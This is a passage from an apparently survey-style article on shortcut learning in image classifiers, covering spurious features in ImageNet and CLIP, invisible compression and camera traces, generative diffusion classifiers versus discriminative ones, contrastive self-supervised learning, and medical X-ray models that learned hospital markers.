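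Each new combination in these experiments adds both variation and counterexamples to the rule linking angle and model, so the results can't separate the two effects. Another experiment suggests that variety can reduce accuracy when it correlates with the label. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained networks on images in several styles, such as paintings, clip art and sketches, and tested them on classes they had never seen in the test style. Training on more styles improved accuracy, but networks that had seen some classes in the test style did worse on the remaining classes than networks that had never seen the style. A plausible reason is that the style had become a shortcut. If only some classes appear as sketches in training, being a sketch is evidence for those classes and against the others.

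### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

ImageNet-1k has over a million photographs, but many of its classes still contain shortcuts. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes for features that make a network predict a class even when the object is missing. For example, a network may label a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in it. The researchers call such features harmful to distinguish them from context that a network uses as extra evidence but that doesn't mislead it on its own.

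They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because changing an image to raise such a network's score tends to produce recognisable objects instead of noise. For each class $k$, they multiplied the backbone's output by the last layer's weights for that class. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images of the class differ most. This splits the network's score for the class into separate contributions:

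$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is one component's contribution. For hummingbirds, one component corresponded to feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs, and part of one is visible in another 15%.

For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise that component. They kept the ten components whose images gave the highest confidence for the class. A person then looked at each generated image, the five training photographs with the highest values for the component, and heat maps of the regions involved. The person marked the component as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

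To test other networks, the researchers built Spurious ImageNet, which covers 100 of these features with 75 real photographs each. Every photograph shows the feature but not the object. The score for a feature is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random photograph showing only the feature. A network that doesn't depend on the feature should score 1. A score of 0.9 means that in a tenth of such pairs, the photograph without the object comes out ahead. The table gives averages over the 100 features:

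| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | Trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k therefore reduced reliance on these features but did not remove it, and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k brought a little of it back. Web-scale pretraining did no better. CLIP-type networks pretrained on LAION-2B, which contains about two billion captioned web images, scored 0.879 (ConvNeXt-L) and 0.912 (ViT-L).

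Pretraining on ImageNet-21k probably helps because the dataset has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus (a shortcut for koalas). Its photographs of feeders without hummingbirds are counterexamples to the feeder shortcut. But such counterexamples were not always enough, since networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k still tended to predict "flagpole" whenever an image contained a flag.

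The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers misclassified it, and one of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt. The test is therefore probably hardest for networks similar to those four.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP learns from captions, so nobody has to sort its training images into classes. To classify an image, it compares the image with short texts such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on the classes. When CLIP appeared, it lost much less accuracy on new test sets than ImageNet networks did. On ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set collected in a similar way to the original, most ImageNet networks lost about 12 percentage points and CLIP lost about six.

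Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of images, the kinds of images, the captions used in training, the texts used in classification, and the loss function. Because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other test sets too, the researchers measured effective robustness:

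$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy we would expect an ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy to reach on the new test set. If ordinary networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 63% on the new test set, and another network with 75% on ImageNet reaches 69%, its effective robustness is six percentage points.

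To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained some networks on the images with this text, as CLIP was trained, and others on the same images with ordinary labels. The captions made no difference to effective robustness, and both kinds of network were far less robust than CLIP.

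They then did the reverse, keeping images like CLIP's but removing most of the language. They first trained a network on 14.8 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new test sets, while CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%. The two networks had similar effective robustness.

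In more than a hundred experiments, changing the texts used for classification improved effective robustness only when it also made the network less accurate overall. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. Earlier studies found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. This leaves the kinds of images in the training set as the main cause, though the experiments don't show which property of those images matters.

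Networks trained on web collections may be more robust than those trained on ImageNet because web collections contain images very similar to those in the test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are. The resulting networks lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet networks of equal performance, so near-copies cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that web collections contain more drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered ImageNet down to about a million natural photographs. ResNets trained on these did about as well on artistic renditions as those trained on unfiltered ImageNet, so ImageNet evidently contains few renditions that are useful for training.

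Effective robustness on sketches or new photographs is weak evidence of which features a network uses. More direct tests had found shortcuts in CLIP by 2022. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's original CLIP with Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of the same birds on land. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to a background region in photographs of loggerhead turtles. CLIP's accuracy fell by 54 points, compared with 74 for a ResNet-50 and 31 for an ordinary vision transformer. The turtle result covers a single class, and noise can disrupt a network in ways other than obscuring the background.

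How developers use CLIP also matters. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP's effective robustness drops significantly when a new last layer, trained on ImageNet, replaces the text comparison. The backbone's training images stay the same, but the new layer can learn ImageNet's shortcuts.

### Polar bears on grass

Most robustness tests for CLIP came from research on ImageNet networks, so they may miss shortcuts that are specific to web data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP's errors. They collected wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, a site for recording sightings of plants and animals, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with one CLIP network and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage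 points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group.

The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP network used for selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. Other networks also did worse on the hard group:

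| Network | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
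| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Classifier, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first two rows differ in little besides training set size. Five times as many images from a similar source reduced the drop by less than one point. Stricter filtering and a larger backbone both helped more, though they also raised accuracy on the easy photographs.

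Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to these shortcuts. The gap persists when the networks are about equally accurate on the easy group, as with ViT-B/16 trained on DFN and on ImageNet. However, the researchers chose the hard backgrounds because one CLIP network failed on them, and similar networks are likely to share some of its errors, so the test probably puts CLIP at a disadvantage. The network used for selection had the largest drop, at 30.2 points. Older test sets such as ImageNet-A have the opposite problem, because they contain photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified. Neither kind of test can show which type of training produces fewer shortcuts overall.

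The researchers also prove that learning from captions does not prevent shortcuts. Their simplified CLIP is linear and has one core feature with an average size of 1 and a variance of $\sigma_c^2$. The shortcut has an average size of $\mu$, a smaller variance $\sigma_s^2$, and agrees with the label with a probability $p$ close to 1. If $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma_c^2 + 2)/2$, then with enough data the error on images where the two conflict is at least about

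$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_s^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_c = 1$, $\sigma_s = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ near 1, the error is at least about 66%. The theorem applies when the shortcut is large, uniform and nearly always right, which are the properties that favoured shortcuts in ordinary classifiers too.

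In an experiment that supported this, researchers fine-tuned CLIP on images of objects whose background colour matched the class 80% of the time. The resulting model was no more robust than one given ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named both the object and the background colour.

Later studies question how much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their surroundings before classifying them. The drops for two of the strongest CLIP networks, about 10% and 6%, hardly changed, so backgrounds can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of pixels to see which ones affected CLIP's answers, and attributed the errors mainly to changes in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. This is plausible because a vulture in the sky has its wings spread and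 one in a tree usually doesn't. The background labels are also imprecise, and *SwordBench* (2026) had to merge several overlapping ones, such as grass, green and forest.

The Waterbirds result avoids this problem because the same birds appear on both backgrounds. So CLIP does use backgrounds, but the drops on CounterAnimal overstate how much. CLIP may still do better than other classifiers on shortcuts that come from ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) tested several CLIP networks on features that included 50 found by Neuhaus and colleagues, and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. CLIP did significantly worse with ambiguous class names such as "crane" and with images that contained writing. Training on captioned images also gives a network new cues, such as writing in the picture.

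### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Image compression and particular cameras leave traces in photographs that people don't notice. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks were more sensitive to these traces after pretraining on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k. In August 2026, they published a likely explanation, which is that the traces are correlated with the class labels. Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other, was 0.047 between JPEG settings and class labels in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k.

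Both values are small, so the researchers tested whether such a correlation can cause the sensitivity. They assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. In each version of the dataset, they compressed a chosen share of the images with their class's settings and the rest with random settings. As this share grew, ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression. Its accuracy rose on test images compressed like the training images, but fell on the original test images once the correlation was strong.

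The experiment used 22 JPEG settings for 1,000 classes, so each setting was shared by about 45 classes, and guessing the class from the setting alone would be right about 2% of the time at best. The network still used the settings, presumably because they narrow down the choice and other features can distinguish among the remaining classes. A feature with very low predictivity can therefore still be a useful shortcut in a dataset with many classes.

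Training on one kind of trace also made the network better at detecting others, such as resizing and the make of the camera. Even the network trained on ordinary ImageNet represented JPEG settings well in its early layers, but less well in deeper ones. The network trained on a strong correlation retained this information in its deeper layers.

Captioned web images have similar correlations. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a revised version of LAION-2B, still carry information about their camera settings. The researchers grouped the captions of these images into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained networks with CLIP's loss on three subsets of 6.4 million images each. Cramér's V between camera settings and topics was 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level in the data) and 0.396 in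 these subsets. Camera traces interfered more with recognition when the correlation was stronger. These values aren't comparable to the ImageNet values, which describe different properties and categories.

Generated images may not solve the problem either. A network trained on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on ImageNet, even though the researchers had saved all the generated pictures with the same JPEG settings. The generator had probably learned to reproduce the traces of compression and resizing in its own training images.

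Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k thus made networks less reliant on bird feeders and more sensitive to compression. Nothing suggests that the first change caused the second. ImageNet-1k contains both visible and invisible shortcuts, and the larger dataset happens to have more counterexamples for some objects and a stronger correlation with JPEG settings. Adding images does not remove a correlation that comes from how people take and process photographs, because the new images usually come from the same process.

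Counterexamples also work against invisible shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues compressed every ImageNet-1k image with random settings, which removed the link between compression and class. The network trained on these images could barely do better than chance at telling the settings apart. However, someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can create counterexamples to it.

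## Would a classifier that also models the image ignore fewer features?

A generative classifier might avoid even shortcuts that nobody suspects, because its training rewards learning everything about the image. Generative classifiers have done much better than ordinarily trained ones on some shortcut datasets, but in other experiments some relied more on shortcuts.

The classifiers in the earlier sections are nearly all discriminative, which means that they learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the label. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each label:

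$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the class is. If all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the label under which the image is most probable.

### From removing noise to choosing a label

Most recent generative image classifiers use diffusion models, the technology behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise in a noisy image, given the image's label or caption. It classifies a new image as follows:

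1. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$, and mix the noise with the image to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains.
2. Run the network on $x_t$ once for each label $y$, to get a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)$ of the noise.
3. Compute the squared error $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2$ for each label.
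4. Repeat with other noise and noise levels, average the errors, and choose the label with the lowest average.

The right label helps the network predict what lies under the noise, so it should give the smallest error. The average error approximates $-\log p(x \mid y)$, apart from constants and the weighting of noise levels. Using the same noise for every label makes the comparison less random, and *Noise Matters* (2025) lists this as one way to reduce computation. Instead of averaging the errors, *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) counts each noisy copy as a vote for the label with the lowest error on that copy.

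### Learning a feature and weighting it

A discriminative network can bring its loss close to zero with one feature that predicts the label, which leaves little gradient for learning others. A generative network that has learned to model the lake behind a bird still has to learn about the bird to lower its loss further, because the background doesn't determine what the bird looks like.

But a network that has learned both features may still give them the wrong weights. Suppose that bird and background vary independently within each class of Waterbirds. The evidence from the two then adds up:

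$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{waterbird})}{p(x \mid \text{landbird})} = \log\frac{p(\text{bird} \mid \text{waterbird})}{p(\text{bird} \mid \text{landbird})} + \log\frac{p(\text{background} \mid \text{waterbird})}{p(\text{background} \mid \text{landbird})}$$

Water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds in the training set and 5% of the landbirds, so a water background is 19 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. If the two classes are equally probable, the classifier labels a landbird on water correctly only if it assigns the bird itself more than 19 times as high a probability under "landbird" as under "waterbird". An accurate model of birds would easily meet that threshold, but a model that has learned lakes well and birds poorly might not.

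### Results on five datasets

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative classifiers with standard ones on four image datasets and one text dataset. The image datasets included Camelyon, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, and FMoW, which contains satellite images. The text dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments to label as toxic or not. The generative image classifiers were diffusion models, and the generative text classifier was a small language model that predicts each word from the label and the preceding words.

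In this table, "balanced ERM" is a baseline that samples the classes equally often:

| Dataset and hard test | ERM | Balanced ERM | Generative | Ordinary accuracy, ERM → generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% | 88.8% → 96.8% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% → 91.2% |
| Camelyon, unseen hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% → 98.3% |
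| FMoW, worst region in a new period | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% | 51.1% → 62.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% → 79.8% |

The generative classifiers scored best on every hard test, including against two other remedies for shortcuts. The baselines are low because the researchers trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose the settings without group labels. The best pretrained transformer of Ghosal and colleagues reached 89.3% in the worst group of Waterbirds. The 47-point lead on Waterbirds therefore applies to networks without pretraining, and 79.4% is not the best known result.

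Class frequencies may explain most of the gain on CelebA. The diffusion classifier compares only the errors under each label, so it treats blond and non-blond people as equally common, although just 15% of the training images show blond people. This makes it more likely to answer "blond", which improves its accuracy on blond men whether or not it uses gender. Balanced ERM changes the class frequencies in a similar way and scored only half a point lower. The text classifier also ignores class frequencies, which may partly explain both its higher worst-group accuracy and its lower ordinary accuracy. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes didn't help at all, so something else must explain the gain there.

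On Waterbirds and FMoW, accuracy on the hard test rose with ordinary accuracy along the same trend for generative and discriminative classifiers. The generative classifiers did better on the hard test than their ordinary accuracy would predict only on CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon. Their large gain on Waterbirds may therefore reflect better recognition of birds in general.

### Other possible explanations

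Li and colleagues tested whether something other than the generative objective could explain their results:

- **Fading gradients.** On CivilComments, the discriminative network's gradients on majority examples quickly vanished. The generative network's gradients stayed about equal for majority and minority examples and grew slightly. This fits the argument that generative training keeps providing a signal, though the signal may come from details unrelated to the core feature.
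- **Better representations from modelling the input.** The researchers trained one text network to predict the label alone and another to predict both the text and the label. Their worst-group accuracies were 35.7% and 35.4%, while the generative classifier with the same architecture reached 61.4%. Modelling the input therefore did not help unless the classifier also used that model to choose the label.
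- **Size.** The diffusion network has 395 million weights and ResNet-50 has 26 million. Moving up to ResNet-152 did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds, but even that network is several times smaller than the diffusion network.
- **Pretraining.** A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better on CelebA than one trained from scratch, but it still had less effective robustness than the generative classifier.

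The diffusion classifiers also had some help from pretraining, because they worked on images compressed by a network already trained on other photographs. When the researchers replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, accuracy at the unseen hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the pretrained network had no consistent effect across datasets, but on Waterbirds it accounts for about 18 of the 47 points by which the generative classifier beat ERM.

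### When each kind of classifier wins

To find out when generative classifiers have an advantage, Li and colleagues used artificial data much like the lists of numbers that Puli and colleagues used. In each list, the core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ varies around the label, +1 or −1, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut is either $+B$ or $-B$, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Many other numbers in the list are pure noise.

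The discriminative classifier was logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The generative one was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. LDA's weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$$

where $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the class means, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within a class. A feature that varies a lot within a class gets less weight. With unlimited training data, the noise gets no weight and the score works out to

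$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,x_{\text{core}} + \frac{4.44}{B}\,x_{\text{shortcut}}$$

The shortcut contributes 4.44 in one direction or the other, however large $B$ is, so amplifying it has no effect. In contrast, amplifying shortcuts made discriminative networks more likely to rely on them. A typical core feature contributes about 89 when $\sigma$ is 0.15, which easily outweighs the shortcut, but only 5.6 when $\sigma$ is 0.6, and LDA then gets about 37% of the conflicting examples wrong.

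An ideal classifier would get about 16% of them wrong, because a shortcut that is right 90% of the time should contribute only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. LDA doubles that contribution because it models the shortcut with a bell curve, even though the feature takes only two values.

The experiments with limited data followed the same pattern. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and about a thousand noise dimensions, LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. With $\sigma = 0.6$, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and conflicting examples.

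The researchers then varied the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise, using 32 training examples. With a lot of noise, LDA did better on both ordinary and conflicting examples, because logistic regression used the noise to memorise examples. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both. With moderate noise and a strong enough shortcut, logistic regression did better on ordinary examples and LDA on conflicting ones, as in the results for CelebA and CivilComments. But nobody has measured the equivalent of $B$ or the noise in photographs, so we can't use the analysis to predict which classifier will do better on a new dataset.

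### A replication that went the other way

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that comparing LDA with logistic regression mixes two differences. LDA has an exact formula that suits nearly Gaussian data, while logistic regression has to find its weights by gradual optimisation. They therefore used gradient descent to train two small neural networks, with 17,410 and 18,440 weights, on similar data. The generative network, MADE, predicts each number in the input from the label and the numbers before it.

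MADE had lower worst-group accuracy than the discriminative network at every training-set size. Adding noise dimensions reduced MADE's accuracy almost to chance but hardly affected the discriminative network, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found with LDA. A generative network has to model the noise too, which takes up capacity. MADE also describes each number with a single bell curve, although the shortcut's values form two clusters within each class. Its failure may therefore come partly from the same poor fit that causes errors in LDA, and a more flexible generative model might do better.

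The two groups also disagree about CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues compared GPT-2, a language model used as a generative classifier, with BERT, a discriminative text network. For the largest versions trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 36.7% for GPT-2 and 42.2% for BERT. Li and colleagues found an eight-point advantage for the generative classifier, but unlike Kasa and colleagues, they selected their models by an accuracy that counts both classes equally.

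The smallest GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy of zero and an overall accuracy of 88.6%. These scores match those of a classifier that labels every input "not toxic", so this result is not evidence about shortcuts. The larger versions learned the task but still did worse than BERT. These experiments used text and artificial data, so they weaken the general claim for generative classifiers more than they weaken the Waterbirds result.

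### Backgrounds and large objects

Image generators can classify an image without further training, by comparing their errors on it under different captions, such as "a photo of a dog". Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found that the generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99% when used this way, higher than that of any earlier network. However, shape bias does not measure reliance on backgrounds.

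Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested backgrounds directly. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder, on 20 ImageNet classes:

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
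| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the background changed, while OpenCLIP lost 6 to 7. In a related test, the classifiers had to choose between two captions that differed in one object. Stable Diffusion 2 was right 95.3% of the time when the largest object differed, but only 58.5% when a smaller one did. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7% to 76.8%.

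Fathi and colleagues attribute both results to the classifier adding up its errors over the whole image, which gives large regions more influence. Their maps show that most of the error falls on the background. The maps are weaker evidence than the accuracies, because background error that is the same under every label cancels out when the classifier compares labels.

In pictures of two fruits, the diffusion classifier gave one fruit the other's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. The two systems also differ in architecture and training, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the generative objective.

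### Is it the denoising?

Diffusion models train on noisy images, which might make a model robust even if it isn't generative. Adding noise to the training images of an ordinary ResNet-50 raised its shape bias. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) examines this possibility by testing a generative classifier that doesn't remove noise. The classifier turns an image into a series of codes, from coarse to fine, and predicts each level from the label and the coarser levels.

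On ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the new classifier was right 89.3% of the time and a diffusion classifier 90.3%. On sketches, the diffusion classifier scored 53.7%, the new classifier 34.0% and an ordinary ResNet-50 45.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robustness to sketches probably comes from denoising. The two generative classifiers differ in architecture and size as well, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The sketch test also differs from Waterbirds, whose training data contain a known shortcut.

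### One set of passes per label

A discriminative classifier computes the scores for all labels in a single pass. The diffusion classifiers of Li and colleagues used 100 samples of noise for each label, so classifying an image takes 200 passes with two classes and would take 100,000 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers say this requires too much computation to be practical.

In the experiment with 100 ImageNet classes, the diffusion classifier needed about 415 trillion arithmetic operations per image, roughly 100,000 times as many as ResNet-50. The classifier of Chen and colleagues needed 89 times fewer operations than the diffusion classifier, but still more than 1,000 times as many as ResNet-50. Their classifier computes the probability of an image in a single pass per label, and uses the coarse codes to rule out all but ten classes before using the fine codes.

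### Does training without labels avoid shortcuts?

A self-supervised network can't learn during training that water goes with the label "waterbird", but it can still find a shortcut for the task it trains on. In contrastive training, the method behind SimCLR, the network has to match two altered copies of the same image among copies of other images. If $s^+$ is the similarity between the vectors of the matching copies and $s_i^-$ the similarity to the copy of another image $i$, the loss is

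$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar wrong images count. If every image has a distinctive colour that survives the alterations, the network can find the matching copy by colour alone, without learning shape.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that this is a property of the loss itself. If the features are independent and evenly distributed, and the number of other images is unlimited, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or discards any given feature. Better optimisation therefore cannot guarantee that a network learns every feature.

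Researchers trained 33 ResNet-18 networks with SimCLR on Trifeature, the dataset of coloured, textured shapes, and measured how well a linear probe could predict each feature from the networks' representations. Networks with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. On a second dataset, which combined handwritten digits with photographs of objects, networks with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better but the objects worse.

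Lowering the temperature, or choosing comparison images that the network found hard to tell apart, made the network learn shape and texture better but colour worse. If the comparison images all have the same colour, colour doesn't help the network find the match, so it learns something else and may lose colour. To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues shift the image vectors during training in the direction that most increases the loss, which weakens whichever features the network currently uses. The network trains on both the original and the shifted vectors. With this method, the network lost fewer features and performed better on photographs and medical images.

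Later work also treats shortcuts as a problem for self-supervised networks. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes methods that try to reduce them by reweighting the training images or creating more varied views of each image, and points out that these methods are unreliable when the shortcut can't be observed. *Complexity begets simplicity*, a study of fossil images, added only a linear classifier to the self-supervised backbone DINOv3, without retraining the backbone. The study argues that this makes shortcuts less likely than training a whole convolutional network does, because far fewer weights can adapt to them. Even so, when the researchers grouped images of foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) by their DINOv3 vectors, some groups reflected imaging artefacts.

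## How do shortcut features show up in deployed classifiers, and how are they found?

Many of the documented cases of shortcut learning are research models for medicine or wildlife monitoring, which researchers tested before anyone relied on them.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% in the NIH set, so the hospital an image came from strongly predicted its label. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives an image with pneumonia a higher score than one without it (0.5 for guessing).

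A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2}(1 + p_1 - p_0)$$

where $p_1$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $p_0$ the share of the other images that do. Over the whole collection these are 91.5% and 20.1%, which gives 0.857. On the test images, Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

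A network can easily apply such a rule. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It picked up the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, and these tokens differ between hospitals.

The network did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on. Its AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled AUC of 0.931 was too high because the network could also raise it by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. The Indiana figure is imprecise, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

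### Why a test set from the same source cannot reveal the problem

A random split preserves the shortcut, here the link between hospital and disease, as it did with the stars and moons. Developers also use images from the same source to decide when to stop training, which favours networks that use the shortcut.

To show the effect, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column is calculated from the pneumonia rates using the formula above.

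| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer who chose among these networks by the usual test would pick the one that did worst in Indiana.

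Shortcuts can also arise when a network is trained and tested within a single hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with 100% accuracy on portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

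### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images, where both classes came from the same region, also did badly on outside data. Simpler networks and stricter labels didn't eliminate the drop in performance.

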